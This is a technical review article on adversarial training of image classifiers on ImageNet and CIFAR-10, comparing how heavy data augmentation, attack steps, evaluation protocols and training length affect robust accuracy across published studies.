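# Data augmentation and long training schedules in adversarial training on ImageNet

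## Adversarial training on ImageNet and how its results are measured

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers resist adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that cause the classifier to give a wrong answer. It trains the network on images that an attack has just perturbed to fool that network, instead of on the original images. Most early work used CIFAR-10, which consists of 32-by-32-pixel images. ImageNet-1k has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training photographs, which networks usually process at 224 by 224 pixels, so experiments on it need far more computation and are less common.

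Two experiments gave opposite results for heavy augmentation, the strong random alteration of training images (RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix) that is standard in ordinary ImageNet training. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) removed it from the adversarial training of XCiT-S12, a transformer, and accuracy under attack rose by 9.42 points. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) added it to the adversarial training of ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network, and accuracy under attack rose by 4.9 points.

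### The objective and one training step

The usual formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote adversarial training as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here x is an image, y its label, θ the network's weights, L the loss (normally cross-entropy) and δ the perturbation. Under the constraint on the inner maximum, no pixel value may change by more than ε, the perturbation radius. In the inner problem, an attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most, while in the outer problem the trainer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

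Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Each PGD step computes

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)$$

which moves every pixel value by α in whichever direction raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from where it started. A single step of size ε is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM.

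In practice one training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels.
2. Augment the images: crop and flip them and, under a heavy recipe, also distort them, blend them with one another or paste pieces of one into another.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run one to three attack steps on the augmented images.
4. Feed the perturbed batch through the network, compute the loss and update the weights.

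Training uses each perturbed image only once. The next time the same photograph comes up, the attack starts again against the updated network. Augmentation comes before the attack, so the network trains on images that are both distorted and adversarially perturbed. Several explanations of the conflicting results depend on this combination.

Singh and colleagues replaced plain PGD with APGD, which adjusts the step size automatically. Croce and Hein (2020) designed APGD in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* because the success of PGD depends strongly on a manually chosen step size. APGD starts with steps of 2ε and adds a momentum term. At preset checkpoints it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving at the current step size. After each halving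 it resumes from the best point found. The user chooses only the number of steps. Using APGD for training made a modest difference on ConvNeXt-T. With two steps each, Singh and colleagues got 46.5% robust accuracy from APGD and 45.4% from PGD, but clean accuracy was 1.8 points lower with APGD.

### The radius and the number of attack steps

Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The usual radius on ImageNet is 4/255, which lets the attacker change each value by at most 4. CIFAR work usually allows 8/255. The attacker can change every value independently, and a 224-by-224 color image has 150,528 values, compared with 3,072 in a CIFAR image, so the smaller ImageNet radius does not make the attacker weak.

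Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, as much computation as an ordinary weight update. Ten-step attacks, common in CIFAR training, would therefore multiply the computation for an ImageNet run by about eleven. Even with a one-step attack, Debenedetti and colleagues needed 19.5 hours on 64 TPUv4 cores to train XCiT-S12 for 110 epochs (passes through the training set). Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) used three PGD steps in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, also to save time.

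Using fewer attack steps apparently sacrifices little robustness at 4/255. Singh and colleagues trained the same ConvNeXt-T variant for 50 epochs with one step and with two, and reached 46.4% and 47.5% robust accuracy. In longer runs, a third step added 0.7 points for that network and 0.14 for a larger one. But one step can be too few. Debenedetti and colleagues' largest XCiT was less robust than their medium one until they trained it with a second step. At 8/255, one-step training of XCiT-S12 produced label leaking, in which the network learns to identify the correct class from the perturbation itself, and adding a second step fixed this as well.

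### The networks

Nearly all the results come from five families of network. The parameter counts below are from Singh and colleagues, except those for Swin-S, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, which are from Liu and colleagues. For networks that both papers cover, Liu and colleagues give counts about 5 percent lower.

| Network | Design | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | The standard convolutional network of the 2010s, with shortcut connections around its layers | 25 |
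| ViT and DeiT | Vision transformer: cuts the image into 16-by-16 patches and relates them by attention. DeiT is the same architecture with a different training recipe | S: 22; M: 39; B: 87 |
| XCiT | Transformer whose attention works across feature channels instead of across patches | S12: 26; M12: 46; L12: 104 |
| Swin | Transformer that lowers its resolution in stages, as convolutional networks do | S: 47; B: 88; L: 187 |
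| ConvNeXt | ResNet rebuilt with design ideas from transformers, but still fully convolutional | T: 29; S: 50; B: 89; L: 189 |

DeiT matters mostly for its training recipe. It combines heavy augmentation with a weight decay of 0.05, which steadily pulls the weights toward zero. The recipe was adopted for ordinary training of XCiT, ConvNeXt and many other models, and Debenedetti and colleagues call it canonical.

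A plain ViT is isotropic, meaning that once the image is split into a grid of patches, every block works at the same resolution. ConvNeXt and Swin shrink the grid as the network gets deeper. Singh and colleagues also trained an isotropic ConvNeXt with 22 million parameters, which uses convolutions without shrinking the grid and so helps separate the effects of the two.

The other architectural term, ConvStem, refers to a few convolutional layers that reduce the image's resolution gradually, four for a ViT and two for the small ConvNeXt. They replace the first step of a standard ViT or ConvNeXt, which cuts the image into separate patches in a single operation. A ConvStem adds at most 3.3% to the parameter count of the networks that Singh and colleagues tested. When they trained with only random cropping and random starting weights, it raised the robust accuracy of ViT-S from 31.8% to 34.4%,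 but that of ConvNeXt-T only from 37.1% to 37.6%. XCiT has convolutional layers at its input by design, so differences between XCiT and a plain ViT may partly reflect their stems.

### Passes per image

Singh and colleagues measure training compute in passes per image rather than epochs, because an epoch with three attack steps takes about twice as long as an epoch with one. Each epoch counts as one pass per attack step plus one for the weight update. The 110 epochs of one-step training in the light recipe therefore come to 110 × (1 + 1) = 220 passes. Fifty epochs with two steps come to 150 passes, and 300 epochs with three steps come to 1,200.

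By this count, Singh and colleagues got a better result with less training. Their ConvNeXt-T reached 46.5% after 150 passes, while the ConvNeXt-T of Debenedetti and colleagues reached 44.4% after 220. But the count excludes the ordinary ImageNet training that Singh and colleagues' networks had already gone through. For the small networks with a ConvStem, they ran another 100 epochs of ordinary training themselves, which brings a 150-pass run to 250 passes, more than Debenedetti and colleagues used. Where suitable weights are free to download, as they were for the standard ConvNeXt-T, whoever runs the experiment can still do less training.

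### Clean accuracy and what robustness costs

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Adversarial training usually lowers it, but papers seldom report by how much because they compare robust models only with each other. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports the difference for all 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust classifiers. On average, their clean accuracy was 8.52 points lower than that of the same architecture after ordinary training, with differences ranging from a loss of 20.51 points to a gain of 0.39.

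The average probably understates the loss for the older networks, since Bunzel took their reference accuracy from the original training recipes rather than later, better ones. It also describes a somewhat stagnant field, as the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. XCiT allows a closer comparison because Debenedetti and colleagues trained all three sizes with both ordinary and adversarial training. Ordinary training for 100 epochs gave clean accuracies of 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65%, and adversarial training lowered these by 8.0, 7.7 and 8.9 points.

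### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack. It depends on the attack used, because an attack can miss perturbations that would cause a misclassification. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value.

Plain PGD can leave that bound far too high. Besides the fixed step size, Croce and Hein blamed the cross-entropy loss. When a network assigns nearly all its probability to the correct class, the gradient of this loss shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. They showed this on a published CIFAR-10 model by dividing its outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions. The gradients came back, and the same attack gave a much more accurate picture of the model's robustness. Their remedy was a loss that does not depend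 on the scale of the outputs, the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

The z are the network's outputs before they are converted to probabilities, and π₁ and π₃ are the indices of the largest and third largest. Multiplying all outputs by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio does not change.

AutoAttack, now the standard test, combines four attacks:

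- APGD on the cross-entropy loss (APGD-CE);
- APGD on a version of the DLR loss that aims at nine specific wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the decision;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

The first three attacks run for 100 iterations each, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. When Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on more than 50 published defenses, it lowered the reported accuracy of nearly all of them, 13 of them by more than 10 points. On adversarially trained ImageNet models, the two APGD attacks account for most of the successful attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues found that after both had run on XCiT-S12, FAB fooled the model on one more image and Square Attack on none.

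RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 4/255 on a fixed set of 5,000 of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Robust accuracy below refers to accuracy on this test unless otherwise stated.

### Comparing numbers across papers

Many published ablations use something cheaper, and a difference of a point or two between papers may come from the test alone.

Weaker attacks give higher robust accuracy and can also change which model ranks higher. Before a second attack step was added to its training, the large XCiT beat the medium one under ten-step PGD, 52.22% to 51.50%, but lost to it under APGD-CE, 46.14% to 47.58%. Singh and colleagues used a shortened APGD for some of their larger comparisons and reported that its results differed from those of full AutoAttack by 1 to 2 percentage points.

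The choice of test images has an effect of similar size. Liu and colleagues ran AutoAttack on several models, including the three public XCiT models, using 1,000 random validation images. The XCiT models scored 43.1%, 47.0% and 49.6%, against 41.78%, 45.24% and 47.60% on the RobustBench images. All three scored higher on the sample of 1,000, so it seems slightly easier. Chance alone could explain this, because at accuracies near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 points for a random sample of 1,000 images and about 0.7 for one of 5,000. Comparisons between networks are safer when all of them are tested on the same images. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) still uses both scales, giving accuracies on 1,000 images for its main networks and choosing its additional ones by their RobustBench rank.

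Results on the 100-class subset require more caution. Debenedetti and colleagues searched for their recipe on 100 random ImageNet classes and measured the results with APGD-CE only. XCiT-S12 scored 54.80% in that setting, but 28.70% on all 1,000 classes with the canonical recipe and full AutoAttack. Subset scores can be used to rank training choices, but they are a poor guide to scores on the full dataset.

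Papers also differ in which checkpoint they test. Debenedetti and colleagues kept the one with the best FGSM accuracy on the test set, while Singh and colleagues chose theirs using 4,000 separate images. With either method, the published figure would not show a late decline in robustness (robust overfitting). Input resolution also affects results. Testing a ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem on images of 256 pixels a side instead of 224 raised its robust accuracy from 56.1% to 57.3% with no further training.

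None of this explains the conflicting results on heavy augmentation, because the loss of 9.42 points and the gain of 4.9 were both measured with full AutoAttack at 4/255 on the 5,000 RobustBench images. The training runs, however, were very different. XCiT-S12 started from random weights and trained for 110 epochs against a one-step attack, while ConvNeXt-T started from a network already trained on clean images and trained for 50 epochs against a two-step attack. The baselines also differed, since Debenedetti and colleagues compared heavy augmentation with a light mixture of resizing, cropping, flips and color jitter, and Singh and colleagues compared it with random cropping alone.

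## How RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix and label smoothing change a training example

Heavy augmentation combines several methods. RandAugment and Random Erasing change the image but not its label, while MixUp and CutMix combine two images and their labels. Label smoothing, which is usually used with these methods, changes only the label.

Papers name weaker augmentation inconsistently. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes call their light mixture "basic", while Singh and colleagues use that word only for random cropping. The table uses each word in only one sense.

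| Level | What happens to the image | What happens to the label | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Random cropping | Nothing | Baseline of Singh and colleagues |
| Light | Random resizing and cropping, horizontal flips, color jitter (small random changes of color and brightness) | Nothing | Light recipe of Debenedetti and colleagues |
| Heavy | Cropping and flips, then RandAugment, MixUp, CutMix and usually Random Erasing | Mixed along with the images, and usually smoothed | Canonical recipe; main models of Singh and colleagues |

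Even heavy recipes differ. Liu and colleagues list color jitter, RandAugment, Random Erasing and MixUp among their settings, but not CutMix.

### RandAugment and Random Erasing

RandAugment applies N random distortions in a row, all at the same strength M. *RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) used a list of 14 distortions, which includes rotating, shearing and shifting the image, changing its color, contrast, brightness or sharpness, and leaving it unchanged. Each draw picks from the full list with equal probability, so two draws allow 14² = 196 sequences. The scale for M originally ran from 0 to 10. Earlier methods had needed a separate, compute-heavy search for a good set of distortions. With only N and M to tune, RandAugment raised the ordinary ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76.3% to 77.6%, matching the best of those methods.

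The usual setting for ImageNet is N = 2 and M = 9. Singh and colleagues also give "a random probability of 0.5". If this is the chance of applying each distortion, an image receives one distortion on average and a quarter of the images receive none. Liu and colleagues write their setting as "rand-m9-mstd0.5-inc1", where the 0.5 seems to describe how much the magnitude varies randomly. Two recipes with the same numbers may therefore distort images by different amounts.

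The best augmentation strength depends on the network and the dataset. In ordinary training on CIFAR-10, Cubuk and colleagues found that stronger distortion worked best for wider networks and for larger training sets. The second result is surprising because small datasets are usually thought to need more regularization. They tentatively suggested that strong distortion leaves too little signal in a small dataset, and concluded that small networks and subsets of the data are poorly suited to choosing an augmentation policy. Debenedetti and colleagues chose theirs using both, training an XCiT with 3 million parameters on 100 ImageNet classes. They reasoned that full ImageNet, being larger, should need no more augmentation than the subset. The CIFAR-10 result weakens this argument but does not refute it, because the training involved no attacks.

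Random Erasing overwrites a rectangle of the image. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (2017) applies it to each image with probability p. The program draws an area S and an aspect ratio r, which give a rectangle of height √(S·r) and width √(S/r), and tries random positions and shapes until the rectangle fits inside the image. It then fills the rectangle with random values between 0 and 255. Some versions use zeros instead, or noise that matches the mean and spread of the dataset. *Survey* (2021), a review of such methods, gives p as 0.5, but Singh and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both used 0.25.

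### MixUp and CutMix

MixUp lays one image over another, like a double exposure. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, defined the new image and label as

$$\tilde{x}=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

where each y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The weight λ comes from a Beta(α, α) distribution. A small α makes most values of λ fall near 0 or 1, so that one image dominates, and α = 1 makes all values equally likely.

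MixUp's standard strength is α = 0.8, at which the fainter image contributes 23% of the blend on average, compared with 10% at α = 0.2. This is strong by the standards of the original ImageNet experiments, in which Zhang and colleagues saw improvements for α between 0.1 and 0.4 and underfitting when α was large. They also found that larger networks and longer runs benefited most. MixUp lowered the error of ResNet-50 only from 23.5% to 23.3% in 90 epochs, but from 23.6% to 22.1% in 200 epochs, although the extra training did not help the network without MixUp.

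*On Mixup Regularization* (2020) proves that MixUp amounts to transforming every image and label in a fixed way and then adding random perturbations with a mean of zero. Training with both MixUp and an attack therefore exposes a network to two kinds of perturbation, a large random one and a small one chosen to cause errors.

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another. In the notation of Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*,

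$$\tilde{x}=M\odot x_A+(1-M)\odot x_B,\qquad \tilde{y}=\lambda y_A+(1-\lambda)y_B$$

Here M is a mask with zeros inside the rectangle and ones elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. In an image of width W and height H, the rectangle measures W√(1−λ) by H√(1−λ), so it covers a fraction 1−λ of the area, which is also the weight of its label. Debenedetti and colleagues describe the area as proportional to λ, but their formulas for the sides agree with the original. Yun and colleagues set α to 1.

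Yun and colleagues criticized MixUp images as locally ambiguous and unnatural, whereas every pixel of a CutMix image comes from a real photograph. In their ResNet-50 comparison, the ordinary ImageNet error was 23.68% without either method, 22.58% with MixUp and 21.40% with CutMix. They trained all these networks for 300 epochs because MixUp, CutMix and similar methods need more epochs to converge.

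### Label smoothing

Label smoothing takes a little of the target probability away from the correct class and spreads it over all classes. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced it as a form of regularization. With a smoothing parameter s and C classes, the new target for class k is

$$q'(k)=(1-s)\,q(k)+\frac{s}{C}$$

where q is the original label. This is the average result of keeping the label with probability 1−s and otherwise replacing it with a class drawn at random. The usual value is s = 0.1. With 1,000 classes, the correct class gets a target of 0.9001 and every other class gets 0.0001.

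With a hard label (1 for the correct class, 0 elsewhere), the network can always lower its loss by becoming more confident in the correct class. With a smoothed label, the loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the targets, and any further confidence raises it. Label smoothing gave a small gain in ordinary training at first, which *Deep Visual Re-Identification with Confidence* (2019) puts at about 0.2 points on ImageNet.

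The effect of label smoothing can also depend on the other techniques used with it. Yun and colleagues trained a large convolutional network on CIFAR-100 with label smoothing and with Cutout, a relative of Random Erasing that blanks out a square. The error was 16.45% with neither, 16.73% with smoothing alone, 16.53% with Cutout alone and 15.61% with both. An experiment that adds or removes a single component can therefore be misleading about its value.

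### The canonical recipe

Convolutional networks have useful assumptions about images built in, for example that neighboring pixels are related. Vision transformers have far fewer and must learn such regularities from their training data. The first ones did well only after training on very large datasets, such as ImageNet-21k, with 14 million images, or the even larger JFT-300M.

Touvron and colleagues, who created DeiT in 2021, and Steiner and colleagues, in *How to Train Your ViT?* (2022), then showed that ImageNet-1k could be enough. According to Debenedetti and colleagues, both groups found that transformers needed strong augmentation to make up for the missing assumptions. With this augmentation and strong regularization, the transformers reached the same performance with about a tenth of the data.

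DeiT's canonical recipe consists mainly of MixUp, CutMix, RandAugment and Random Erasing, along with the AdamW optimizer and a weight decay of 0.05. The recipe still helps in ordinary training. When Debenedetti and colleagues trained four modern networks without attacks, clean accuracy was 1.1 to 2.2 points lower with light augmentation than with the canonical recipe, though the weight decay also differed for most of the networks.

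Researchers dropped parts of the recipe when they carried it over to adversarial training. DeiT also used repeated augmentation, which shows each batch three times. Debenedetti and colleagues left this out of nearly all their runs because it would have taken as much compute as tripling the number of epochs. ConvNeXt had used stochastic depth, which randomly skips layers during training, but Singh and colleagues left it out. Debenedetti and colleagues also tested the canonical augmentation on ImageNet in runs of only 110 epochs, about a third of the 300 that Yun and colleagues had considered necessary for CutMix without any attack.

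### Where the attack comes in

A heavy recipe augments images in two stages before the attack. The program first alters each image on its own by cropping, flipping, RandAugment and perhaps erasing. It then combines the image with another from the batch by MixUp or CutMix, combines their labels with the same λ, and smooths the combined label. The attack keeps every pixel value within ε of the combined image, not of either original, and the weight update uses the smoothed label.

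Attacking the images before mixing them would weaken the attack. If the program perturbed two photographs separately and then blended them with λ = 0.7, the first perturbation would shrink to 70% of its size and the second to 30%. Their sum would still stay within ε, because the two weights add up to 1, but both would have been computed for images that the network doesn't train on. Erasing a rectangle after the attack would also delete part of the perturbation. When the attack comes last, it can use the full radius ε at every pixel of the training image.

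These calculations use a photograph of a dog and one of a cat, both 224 by 224 pixels, with label smoothing of 0.1 over 1,000 classes. With MixUp at λ = 0.7, the target for the dog is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.0001 = 0.6301 and the target for the cat is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.0001 = 0.2701. CutMix at λ = 0.75 pastes a box with sides of 224 × √0.25 = 112 pixels, which covers a quarter of the image. The last row of the table gives the lowest cross-entropy any network could reach on the training example, using natural logarithms.

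| | Dog photograph, smoothing only | MixUp, λ = 0.7 | CutMix, λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target for dog | 0.9001 | 0.6301 | 0.6751 |
| Target for cat | 0.0001 | 0.2701 | 0.2251 |
| Target for each other class | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Lowest possible loss | 1.01 | 1.56 | 1.52 |

The attack at ε = 4/255 can then change each colour value by up to 4 on the 0–255 scale. Suppose a pixel's red value is 200 in the dog photograph and 100 in the cat photograph. MixUp gives 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170, which the attack can move to anything from 166 to 174. CutMix gives 100 if the pixel lies inside the pasted box and 200 if it lies outside, before the attack. MixUp therefore changes the dog photograph's value by 30, and CutMix changes it by 100 inside the box. The attack's smaller change can still matter more, because the attack coordinates its changes across the whole image to raise the loss.

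Training losses from different recipes are not comparable because the lowest possible loss depends on the recipe. A loss of 1.6 is close to the minimum for the MixUp example but poor for a plain photograph with a hard label.

### Which label the attack uses

The attack also needs a label, which could be either the mixed and smoothed label or a hard label for the dominant class. Mądry and colleagues' formula has the same loss in the inner and outer problems, which implies that the attack uses the mixed and smoothed label. Singh and colleagues state that their attack maximizes cross-entropy, but cross-entropy can be computed with either label.

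The choice affects the direction of the attack. For a network that gives class k the probability p and has q as its target, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the network's output for that class is p − q. To raise the loss, the attack pushes the output up where this difference is positive and down where it is negative. Suppose the network gives the MixUp example above a probability of 0.80 for dog and 0.15 for cat:

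- Against the mixed label, the differences are +0.17 for dog and −0.12 for cat, so the attack makes the network even more certain that it sees a dog.
- Against the hard label "dog", they are −0.20 and +0.15, so the attack pushes the network from dog toward cat.

The second attack initially moves the probabilities closer to the targets 0.6301 and 0.2701, which makes the example easier for the network to learn from and defeats the purpose of the attack. The two attacks conflict less when the network is less certain. At probabilities of 0.40 for dog and 0.10 for cat, both attacks lower the dog probability, and only the cat probability moves in opposite directions.

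Two implementations of the same heavy augmentation recipe could therefore train on rather different perturbations, so a difference in their results may not come from the augmentation itself.

### Memorizing and fitting

Heavy augmentation can help or hurt robustness. It makes the training images harder to memorize, because the network almost never sees the same version of an image twice. This should help if the network would otherwise become robust only on its training images. But augmentation also makes the training examples harder to fit, which should hurt if the network already struggles with the attacks.

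Zhang and colleagues observed both effects in an experiment without attacks. They replaced half of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained a ResNet-18. By the end of training, the network had memorized all but 0.64% of the false labels, and its test error was 44.6%. With very strong MixUp (α = 32), it failed to learn 85.71% of the false labels and the test error fell to 12.7%, but the error on training images with correct labels rose from 0.26% to 5.84%. The trade was worth making in this case because memorizing false labels had greatly increased the test error.

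Heavy augmentation may be less worthwhile in adversarial training, where the network must correctly classify every image within ε of each training image. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this takes much more capacity than ordinary training, and that heavily augmented images use up capacity without an equivalent benefit on new images. They also suggest that the attack already acts as a regularizer, which would reduce the need for augmentation. They proposed both explanations after seeing their results, and neither is based on a direct measurement of capacity.

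Robust accuracy on the original, unmixed training images can help show whether augmentation mainly prevents memorizing or mainly makes fitting harder. If it mainly prevents memorizing, robust accuracy should fall on the training images and rise on the test images. If it mainly makes fitting harder, robust accuracy should fall on both.

The two effects should also depend differently on the rest of the setup. A larger network, more epochs or clean initialization should make hard examples easier to fit, but larger networks and longer training also allow more memorization. Heavy augmentation should therefore perform worst in short runs of small networks that start from random weights, and become more useful as networks grow and training lengthens.

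## Robust overfitting and the CIFAR evidence on augmentation and long training

In adversarial training, a network can keep becoming more robust on its training images while becoming less robust on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this robust overfitting. Their experiments made many researchers doubt that strong augmentation or long schedules were worth using. Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in 10 classes. The CIFAR results below use a radius of 8/255 unless otherwise stated.

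### The learning curve

Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with extra channels in each layer, against a ten-step PGD attack. The learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, started at 0.1 and dropped by a factor of 10 at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy against PGD on the test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, although robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. Clean accuracy on the test images rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so a researcher who tracked only clean accuracy would have missed the decline.

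The timing suggested that the sudden drop in learning rate might cause robust overfitting, so Rice and colleagues tried four smoother schedules on a smaller network, ResNet-18. Robust overfitting occurred with all four, and none reached as high a peak. With the cyclic schedule, which raises the learning rate and then lowers it to zero, the best checkpoint came near the end of training. But extending that schedule from 200 to 300 epochs made both the best and the final checkpoint worse.

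A short run can avoid the decline. With a one-step attack and a cyclic learning rate, a 50-epoch run ended at 46.8% robust accuracy, about the same as the best checkpoint (46.3%) of a 200-epoch run with sudden learning-rate drops. The number of epochs had to be chosen carefully, because fewer gave a weaker network and more brought the overfitting back.

Using a smaller network did not help either. When Rice and colleagues doubled the width of the Wide ResNet, robust accuracy rose from 56.8% to 58.2% at the best checkpoint and from 48.6% to 51.2% at the final one, though the larger network still lost 7 points between the two checkpoints.

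### Why early stopping matched the other remedies

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on images held out from training. With 1,000 held-out images, Rice and colleagues got 53.1% robust accuracy from ResNet-18, almost the same as the 53.3% of the checkpoint that did best on the test set. Early stopping also removed the apparent advantage of newer methods. TRADES, which adds a penalty for changes in the network's predictions under attack, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%, but this came from an early checkpoint, and accuracy fell to 49.4% when TRADES was trained to the end. Plain PGD training reached 56.8% when stopped early.

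Rice and colleagues then tested whether augmentation could do better. They varied the side of the Cutout square from 2 to 20 pixels and MixUp's α from 0.2 to 2.0. At the end of training, 14 pixels and α = 1.4 worked best. The table also includes a run with 500,000 extra images that another classifier had labeled.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy at the end | Robust accuracy at the best checkpoint | Clean accuracy at the end |
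|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | 53.1% (selected checkpoint) | 53.3% | 81.8% (selected checkpoint) |
| Cutout, 14 pixels | 51.2% | 53.3% | 83.2% |
| MixUp, α = 1.4 | 50.9% | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| Extra images | 52.9% | 59.8% | 77.0% |

Weak augmentation did not prevent robust overfitting, and strong augmentation made the network underfit. Even at the best settings, Cutout and MixUp mostly slowed the decline in robust accuracy without raising its peak, which early stopping already reaches. Only the extra images raised the peak substantially. In that run, robust accuracy varied by almost 10 points from epoch to epoch even late in training, so the 59.8% is probably partly due to picking a lucky epoch.

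These results show that Cutout and MixUp add little to the best single checkpoint of a ResNet-18, but they do not show that augmentation is unhelpful in general.

### Weight averaging makes augmentation useful

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, got a different result by averaging the weights over the course of training. After each update they computed

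$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

where θ is the latest set of weights and θ′ is the running average, which they used for testing. They set τ to 0.999. Their main network was WRN-28-10, a Wide ResNet with 36 million parameters, which they trained with TRADES for 400 epochs. They tested it with a slightly extended form of AutoAttack. The baseline, pad and crop, adds a 4-pixel border to the image and cuts out a random 32-by-32 square.

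| WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy, latest weights | Robust accuracy, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 42.27% | 49.74% |
| Pad and crop | 53.66% | 54.44% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.50% |

The value for CutMix without averaging is calculated from another of their experiments, in which two CutMix networks together scored 56.35%, 3.82 points more than one alone. Without averaging, CutMix gave no improvement over pad and crop, as Rice and colleagues had found for other augmentations. With averaging, it was 3 points better. Chance is unlikely to explain this difference, because in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), an earlier version of the work, ten runs of each recipe varied by only 0.39 points for pad and crop and 0.24 for CutMix.

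With pad and crop, the robust accuracy of the averaged weights fell slowly after the learning rate dropped, while with CutMix it kept rising to the end of the 400 epochs. MixUp also stopped the decline, but the final robust accuracy of its averaged weights was only about a point above the baseline. Models trained with Cutout still overfit, and weight averaging helped them less than it helped models trained with CutMix.

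Rebuffi and colleagues explain the combination as a form of ensembling, in which combining the predictions of several networks cancels out some of their individual mistakes. This works best when the networks are equally accurate but make different mistakes. They compared three checkpoints from the flat part of a CutMix run. Of the 10,000 test images, each checkpoint got an average of 888 wrong that the other two got right. They also say that adversarially trained networks respond almost linearly to small changes, so averaging their weights has nearly the same effect as averaging their predictions.

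When the network overfits, later checkpoints are worse and make the average worse too. The best τ for pad and crop was therefore 0.9925, whereas with CutMix robust accuracy kept improving as τ increased. At a batch size of 512, an average with τ = 0.9925 mostly covers the last 130 or so updates, little more than one epoch, while τ = 0.999 covers about 1,000 updates, or ten epochs.

### Which augmentations worked

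MixUp with averaging worked best at α = 0.2, far below the 1.4 that Rice and colleagues chose. On average, the fainter image makes up 10% of the blend at α = 0.2 and 28% at α = 1.4. One likely reason for the difference in α is that Rice and colleagues chose theirs by robust accuracy at the end of training, which favors a setting strong enough to limit overfitting. Rebuffi and colleagues used early stopping as well as averaging, so they could use a weaker setting. The networks and losses also differed.

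Cutout and CutMix, in contrast, worked best with large squares, about 20 pixels wide, which cover 39% of a CIFAR image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending two images destroys fine detail that robust networks need, while pasting leaves it intact within each region. Their tests of RandAugment, training with one distortion at a time, fit this idea. Invert, which reverses all colors, lowered robust accuracy by 5 to 7 points relative to the median distortion. Posterize, which reduces the number of color levels, lowered it by up to 4 points, and Solarize, which inverts only bright pixels, by up to 2.

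RandAugment reached 55.46% with averaging after a search over its two settings. Removing those three distortions raised this to 56.51%, and adding CutMix to the reduced version gave 58.09%, the best result for this network without extra data. A poor result for standard RandAugment may therefore come from a few harmful distortions rather than from the general approach.

CutMix also improved robustness at every network size tested, but it reduced clean accuracy in small networks. ResNet-18 gained 1.8 points of robust accuracy and lost 2.6 points of clean accuracy. WRN-70-16, with 267 million parameters, gained 2.9 points of robust accuracy and 1.2 points of clean accuracy.

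### Small-scale experiments with transformers

Vision transformers can benefit from augmentation without weight averaging. In *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), Mo, Wu and colleagues started with ViT-B and Swin-B networks that had ordinary training on ImageNet-1k, then adversarially trained them on CIFAR-10 and on Imagenette, a set of 10 ImageNet classes. They trained for 40 epochs against a ten-step attack at 8/255 and lowered the learning rate at epochs 36 and 38.

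Doubling the schedule to 80 epochs did not improve either network and may have done some harm. The test used only one recipe, with simple crops and flips, so it cannot show whether longer training would have helped with CutMix or MixUp. The longer schedule also moved the learning-rate drops to epochs 75 and 78, which left five epochs after the first drop, about the same as before.

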